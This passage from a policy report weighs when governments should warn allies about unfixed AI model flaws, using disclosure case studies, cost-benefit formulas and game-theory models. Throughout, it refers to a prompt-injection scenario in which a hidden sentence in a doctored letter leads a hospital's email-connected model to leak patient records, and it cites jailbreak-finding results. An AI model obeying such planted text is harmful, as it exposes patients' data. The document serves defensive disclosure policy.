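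### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to have AI tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

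The promise of alerts is the most relevant part because it brings governments and developers into the same arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers only companies, and Anthropic's promises after the June order covered only the US government. If OpenAI alerted the Canadian and French governments to a serious incident at the same time as Washington, they would not have to wait for an American agency to pass on the news.

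But an incident is usually something that has already happened. If a tester finds the hidden sentence before anyone has used it, the signatories could reasonably treat it as a flaw that requires no alert. Without a deadline, a company could also wait until it had finished its fix before sending one. An alert might still help people check whether attackers had stolen their records, but it would come too late to prevent the theft.

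The missing signatures limit the promise further. An attack on one company's model often works on others, so an alert that reaches OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google may leave many users exposed. Google and Meta can still learn of a flaw through the Frontier Model Forum, to which both belong, and the US government can through its own arrangements with developers. China has no comparable route, and most of the signatories would probably prefer that when a flaw has no fix.

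It is too soon to say whether anyone has sent an alert under the Call. It would help if the signatories agreed on a contact in each government and a time limit, even if they let the sender decide how much detail to include.

### Incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the Paris Call by making some reports compulsory. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

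The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers gives deadlines for a first report. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

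If an attacker used the hidden sentence to steal thousands of German patients' records, the developer might have to report it as a breach of rights or of cybersecurity. The developer would have no incident to report if a tester found the sentence and nobody had used it. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar gap, because its 24-hour reporting deadline starts only once somebody has exploited a flaw.

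A report under the AI Act goes to European authorities, so a British or Australian hospital would hear of it only if one of those authorities passed it on. The report should cover what happened and what the company is doing about it, but it need not include a working attack. Most hospitals don't need one, because the corrective measures are the part they can use.

Governments have also tried to make their records of incidents easier to compare. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It gives governments the same headings for their reports but does not require them to share those reports with each other.

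### What can reach an ally before a fix

| Channel | Could it carry technical details of an unfixed model flaw to an ally? |
|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | No known route to allies, and it may not accept every kind of model flaw |
| CERT/CC's own cases | Yes, case by case, to counterparts such as those in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands |
| CAISI and AISI | Yes, if their agreements with the developer allow it; no public duty to share |
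| The wider network of institutes | Possibly, through private contact between members; no published procedure for urgent warnings |
| The Paris Call | Possibly, but the promise covers serious incidents and sets no level of detail |
| The EU AI Act | Only to EU authorities, and only after a serious incident |

The link between CAISI and AISI is the most suitable of these channels for sharing a working attack. Both have people who can test it, and they can keep it within a small group. Britain can also turn the result into advice, because AISI has already worked with the NCSC on guidance about Mythos.

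If CAISI found the hidden sentence in a model that hospitals in all five countries used, it could send the doctored letter to the developer and AISI. AISI could confirm within hours that disconnecting the model from email stopped the attack. Britain's NCSC could then tell hospitals to disconnect it without explaining why. Australia and Canada might get the same advice through the network of institutes. New Zealand would probably depend on its own NCSC hearing from another Five Eyes cyber agency, so CAISI would need to involve CISA on the first day.

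## Comparing the cases: whom to tell, how much and when

Seven of the cases left enough of a public record to compare side by side.

| Case | Knew first | Told next | Level of detail | Length of secrecy | Known leak | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | The NSA | Microsoft | Enough to write a patch | About five years | Thieves published the exploit | WannaCry disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts |
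| Trenchant exploits | The contractor that made them | The US government and selected allies, as customers | Working exploits | Thefts continued for about 40 months | The general manager sold at least eight components to a Russian broker | Not publicly known |
| Meltdown and Spectre | Google | Chipmakers, then some of their customers | Full details for chip designers, finished fixes for manufacturers | About seven months | Public Linux patches gave the flaws away | Smaller cloud companies had to rush; no known attacks |
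| Log4Shell | An Alibaba engineer | The Apache Software Foundation | A working example | 15 days | Apparently a test version of the fix, posted publicly | No confirmed use by state hackers during the secrecy |
| SharePoint | A Vietnamese researcher | Microsoft, then its security partners in three waves | Technical details | Up to about two months | Suspected but not proved | Attackers breached more than 400 organisations |
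| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | OpenAI | Two flaws and the attack that combined them | One business day until the fix, two months until publication | None | None |
| Fable 5 | Amazon researchers | US officials and Anthropic | A paper with examples | Days | The press described the technique | Users lost the model for under three weeks |

No known leak came from an allied government that had received a warning. EternalBlue and the Trenchant exploits leaked from the organisations that made them, and the work of fixing Meltdown and Log4Shell seems to have revealed those flaws. This is encouraging but weak evidence for warning allies, because hardly any of these cases involved an early warning to an allied government. The sample is also skewed, because a flaw that five governments quietly shared and fixed would probably never make the news.

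The cases differ most in why the flaws were kept secret. The NSA and Trenchant's customers wanted to keep using the flaws, so the secrecy had no set end. In the other cases, it was meant to last only until a fix was ready. Fable 5 is unusual because most of the known harm came from what a government did after hearing about the flaw. A finder may therefore need to consider how a recipient will react, as well as whether the recipient will leak the information.

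### A rule for telling one more ally

A simple rule can make the trade-off explicit. Telling one more ally is worthwhile when

B > L × (1 − p) × H

- B is the harm the ally avoids by knowing early.
- L is the chance that telling the ally causes a leak.
- p is the chance that the adversary already has the flaw, or will find it before the fix.
- H is the harm if the adversary gets the flaw.

The rule includes (1 − p) because a leak does no extra harm if the adversary would have had the flaw anyway.

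The dollar amounts and leak rates that follow are illustrative. Suppose H is $10 million and L is 2%. At RAND's estimate of 5.7% rediscovery a year, p over a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%, so the expected harm from a leak is about $197,000. For an easily found jailbreak, p might be 50%, which lowers the expected harm to $100,000.

Raising p from 1.4% to 50% only halves the right-hand side, but p also affects B. An early warning mostly helps an ally if somebody attacks before the fix. Suppose an attack would cost the ally's hospitals $5 million and a warning would let them prevent 80% of that, or $4 million. If an adversary that has found the flaw always uses it against the hospitals, B is p times $4 million.

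| Value of p | B | Expected harm from a leak | Tell the ally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4%, from RAND's average rate | $56,000 | $197,000 | No |
| 4.5%, from RAND's rate for new flaws | $180,000 | $191,000 | No, but only just |
| 9.5%, the share of Chrome flaws reported again within three months | $380,000 | $181,000 | Yes |
| 50%, for an easily found jailbreak | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

With these numbers, the answer changes when p is about 4.8%. Measured rediscovery rates for software are both above and below that, so reasonable people could disagree about an ordinary software flaw. They would have much less reason to disagree about a weakly defended AI model.

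The right p for a jailbreak depends on the model's safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. But testers had made 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defences, over more than 1,700 hours, without finding a universal jailbreak. Some adversaries are certainly looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

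For software flaws that only the best AI models can find, p depends on how far behind an adversary's models are. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a CSIS report, says most assessments suggest that China either already has models with similar hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. A 90-day embargo could easily include the month when China gets them.

B can also be close to zero, however high p is, if the recipient cannot act. In 2026, for example, some volunteer developers already had so many flaws to fix that they asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

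### How many allies to tell

If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with ten recipients and 87% with a hundred.

With p at 9.5%, telling ten allies like the one in the example would save them $3.8 million, against about $1.7 million in expected harm from a leak. With p at 1.4%, it would save them $560,000, against about $1.8 million in expected harm. So even a group of ten can be too large for a flaw that an adversary is unlikely to find.

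The rule works better when applied to whole groups than to one recipient at a time. The 11th recipient adds about 1.6 percentage points to the chance of a leak, but the 101st adds only 0.3, because by then the secret has probably leaked already. A government that considered each new recipient separately could keep justifying one more until it had told everybody.

H should also fall as more allies are told, since each ally that takes precautions is one fewer target. The calculation leaves this out, so it somewhat overstates the danger of telling a large group, at least if those allies act on the warning.

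### Sending only the defence

A government can send an ally the defence without explaining the flaw. Suppose the message still has a 2% chance of leaking, but an adversary who reads it has only a 10% chance of working out the attack. L then falls to 0.2%. B also falls, because some hospitals will ignore an unexplained instruction. If the warning now prevents $3 million of harm instead of $4 million and p is 1.4%, B is $42,000, while the expected harm from a leak is about $20,000.

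So the defence alone can be worth sending even when the full details are not. This conclusion depends on the one-in-ten guess. "Do not let this model send email while it reads outside letters" is a strong clue, and if an adversary could always work out the flaw from it, L would return to 2% while B stayed at the lower level. "Take this model off incoming letters" would reveal less, but the hospitals would have to sort the letters by hand.

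### Where the rule breaks down

The 18% and 87% figures assume that recipients leak independently. But ten governments may use the same contractor or file-sharing system, and one intruder there could read all ten copies. Securing the shared system would then reduce the risk much more than removing a few governments from the list.

H is often unknown even after the event. When the National Audit Office reported on WannaCry later in 2017, the Department of Health still did not know what the disruption had cost. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the Fable 5 jailbreak was. A finder who cannot estimate H can instead calculate how large it would have to be to justify silence. In the 50% example, B is $2 million and L × (1 − p) is 1%, so H would have to exceed $200 million.

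The hardest problem is an adversary who reveals nothing. A spy service does not disclose the flaws it finds or the warnings it steals, so p and L could both be higher than the records show. Underestimating p biases the calculation towards silence, while underestimating L biases it towards sharing.

Finally, the rule assumes that the ally will use the warning only to protect itself. If the ally's spies might exploit the flaw, H has to include the harm they could do and the risk that others will notice and copy their attacks.

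### When an adversary uses a flaw

In the worked example, an adversary that has the flaw always attacks before the fix. A real one might wait. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice with three quantities:

- Persistence (P) is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if its owner does not use it now.
- Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does use it now.
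- The stakes are what the owner would gain by using it now, which vary from year to year.

The owner chooses a threshold, T, and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. The value of the exploit is then

V = Pr(stakes ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(stakes ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

where G(T) is the average gain when the stakes reach the threshold, and w is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now.

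In their example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is 100%, the best policy is to wait for stakes of 4 or more, which makes the exploit worth 7.7, compared with 6.4 if it is used every year. If persistence is only 10%, the owner should use it immediately, however low the stakes. The central result is that high persistence favours waiting, while high stealth favours using the exploit sooner.

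Judging by the model, a leak during an embargo is especially dangerous. An adversary who steals a warning knows that a fix is coming, so persistence is low and it makes sense to attack at once. A short embargo still limits how long those attacks can work.

Axelrod and Iliev also predicted that more searching for flaws would lower persistence and lead attackers to use exploits sooner. AI discovery should have the same effect. They treated persistence for browser flaws as close to 100% because a study they cited had found that outsiders rediscovered only 3–5% of Chrome and Firefox flaws over three years. Herr and colleagues later found rediscovery rates of 10.8% for Chrome and 14.0% for Firefox, which implies that attackers would use these exploits sooner.

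They also warned against judging safety by what happens in quiet times, since an attacker may be saving an exploit for a crisis. An allied government that sees no attacks therefore cannot conclude that p is low.

### When a state reports a flaw

*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) studies two rival states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw can stockpile it or tell the maker, who fixes it for both sides. If only one state has the flaw in its stockpile, that state gains 1 and the other loses 1. Leaving the flaw open also harms both states, because criminals can exploit it. If either state tells the maker, neither gains or loses anything.

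The paper's central result is that mutual defence is not stable. If one state always reports flaws, the other does better by stockpiling, unless the harm from leaving the flaw open is as large as the whole advantage. In a second version, where states actually attack, mutual defence is never stable.

Stockpiling becomes less attractive as rediscovery becomes more likely. The payoffs for two evenly matched states imply that, if the chance of rediscovery is 10%, both will stockpile as long as the loss from an open flaw is below 0.82. That limit falls to 0.33 if the chance is 50%, and to 0.05 if it is 90%. If AI is making rediscovery more likely, governments should become more willing to report flaws, even if they care only about their own interests.

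The model includes no allies, and in it a state cannot protect its own side without also protecting its rival. With a private warning, however, the NSA could tell allied hospitals to disconnect a product and keep using the flaw against everyone else. Intelligence agencies may therefore agree more readily to warn allies than to report a flaw to the maker, but this would leave people in countries that receive no warning exposed to attack.

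Economic work on the American equities process treats disclosure as a question of timing. Each extra month of secrecy brings the government some intelligence and adds some risk that others will exploit the flaw. The best time to disclose is when the intelligence from another month of secrecy is no longer worth more than the expected harm. Some factors, such as a product's popularity, increase both the intelligence value of a flaw and the harm it could do.

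By this standard, there are three possible explanations for why the NSA kept EternalBlue for five years. The intelligence may have been worth the eventual damage, the agency may have considered rediscovery but not theft, or it may have overestimated how quickly hospitals would install a patch. Outsiders cannot tell which is right because nobody has published numbers to put into the model.

### An equities process for model flaws

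CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process for handling jailbreaks. They would collect reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity, share information within the US government and decide when to publish. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

The proposal would rate severity on four axes:

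- universality: whether the jailbreak works on one request, on many in one field, or across several fields
- depth: whether it works for a single answer, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself
- unlocks: how dangerous the resulting information or behaviour is
- diffusion: how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak

Unlocks are a rough guide to H, and diffusion is a rough guide to p. Unlike Anthropic's draft scale, these axes also cover biological and chemical weapons.

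The best objection comes from experience with software. In *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*, Aitel and Tait (2016) called the existing process "broken". They argued that it was meant to balance many interests but visibly satisfied none, and that it mainly gave the government public relations cover. An AI version could have the same problem, particularly with the NSA helping to run it.

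The 2017 charter, which came after this criticism, partly addressed it by naming the board's members and criteria. But the government still does not publish how many flaws it withholds, so much of the criticism still applies. A process for AI flaws could address it by publishing its totals from the start.

The process could also avoid most arguments over withholding by treating kinds of flaw differently. A jailbreak of an American chatbot has little value to an American spy agency, which presumably has other ways to get answers from a model. Officials could send jailbreaks to the developer automatically, which would be much faster than waiting for a board to meet. An agency would be more tempted to keep a prompt injection that hijacks a foreign ministry's AI agent. A board would be useful in those cases, and it should have to consider that the same attack may well work on the models in allied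 hospitals.

The steps CNAS lists do not include telling allies. The simplest addition would be a requirement to decide, for every serious flaw, which allies need the defence and which one could help test it.

### Telling allies in stages

American AI companies already share their strongest models in stages, beginning with trusted companies and the US government. CSIS explains that this was meant to give defenders time to prepare before attackers had similar models. Governments could disclose a flaw the same way, telling the developer and one or two close allies before a wider group.

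The main objection is that the allies told last stay exposed longest, and may suspect that politics decided who was told first. They would have some reason to, since the June order gave selected American companies access to Mythos 5 before Britain's testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would avoid this by notifying every affected developer and relevant government at the same time.

The two approaches can be combined by telling all the allies at the same time but giving them different amounts of detail. All ten could receive the defence on the first day, while only two with testing institutes received the working example. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 4%, compared with 18% if all ten received it. The other eight would have to trust the testers but would not have to wait for protection.

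Somebody would still have to choose the two testers. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, asks whether early access to advanced models will stay "private and ad hoc" or become "public, principled, and accountable". The same question applies to early news of a flaw. A published rule would make the choice easier to defend to the allies left out. It could require testers to have secure facilities and to be under no law that forces disclosure to a rival.

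Governments could agree on much of this before the next flaw appears. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports the priorities that more than 20 AI and security leaders identified and ranked for the field. They ranked better sharing of information and incidents second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness, so agreeing in advance on who calls whom may be a good place to start.

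Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) highlights an article that calls for governments, software makers and emergency teams to coordinate disclosure internationally. That would help with staging, but giving every member of a large international body the full details would bring back the problem of the hundred recipients.

### Sharing defences with rivals

Governments have occasionally shared safety technology with an enemy. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to prevent an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing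 how the weapons worked.

Later attempts went less well. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that safer controls would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by Ding, who found that sharing more complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side may expose secrets.

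The best objection to sharing AI defences is that many of them also make AI more capable. RAND gives the example of a test that measures how well a model can hack, which a developer could also use to train a model to hack. A rival's armed forces may also rely on AI in more dangerous situations if models become safer.

A common reply is that Chinese researchers will discover the same techniques anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but thinks even a lead of a few months could matter. A stronger reply is that a warning need not include a technique. Telling a Chinese hospital to disconnect a model from email does not help anyone build a better model. In this respect, such a warning resembles the early permissive action links, which were useful and easy to explain.

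The sharing rule is still hard to satisfy. If the adversary is the Chinese state, telling a Chinese developer about a flaw in its product means assuming that L is close to 100%, because the developer must report the flaw within two days. With H at $10 million and p at 1.4%, the expected harm from sending the full details is about $9.9 million. If the message contains only a defence, and the state has a one in ten chance of working out the attack from it, the expected harm is about $1 million, or $500,000 if p is 50%.

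China's rules do not seem to have become stricter since AI began finding flaws in bulk. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found no amendment to the 2021 rules and no drop in published flaws in Chinese products after the launch of Claude Mythos Preview. More independent researchers received credit for finding these flaws. This suggests that flaws in Chinese products still reach the public, but it does not show what the state does with the reports before publication.

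B is also harder to justify when the recipient is a rival, because a government counts only the benefit to its own side. That benefit could be large if British hospitals use the Chinese model, or if a jailbreak would help anyone in the world make a biological weapon. It would be small for a flaw that exposes only Chinese companies' records.

The safest subjects for regular cooperation are probably those that have the least to do with any particular flaw. Bucknall and colleagues favour shared protocols and ways to verify what an AI developer is doing. RAND prefers non-technical subjects such as incident reporting, which all three of China's main AI regulations required when RAND was writing.

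Rivals could also try to get rid of flaws they both hold. *ExTRUST* (2023) proposes a system for states to reduce their stockpiles of exploits while keeping the contents private. If two states could confirm that they held the same flaw, p would be 100% for each of them, and neither would gain by hiding it from the other. But both might still want to keep using it against third countries, and a state might leave its best exploits out of the comparison.

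Any of this would be easier if the experts already knew one another. Official US–China cooperation on nuclear security has broken down, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. But experts from both countries met near Beijing in July 2026, at a centre the two governments opened together ten years earlier.
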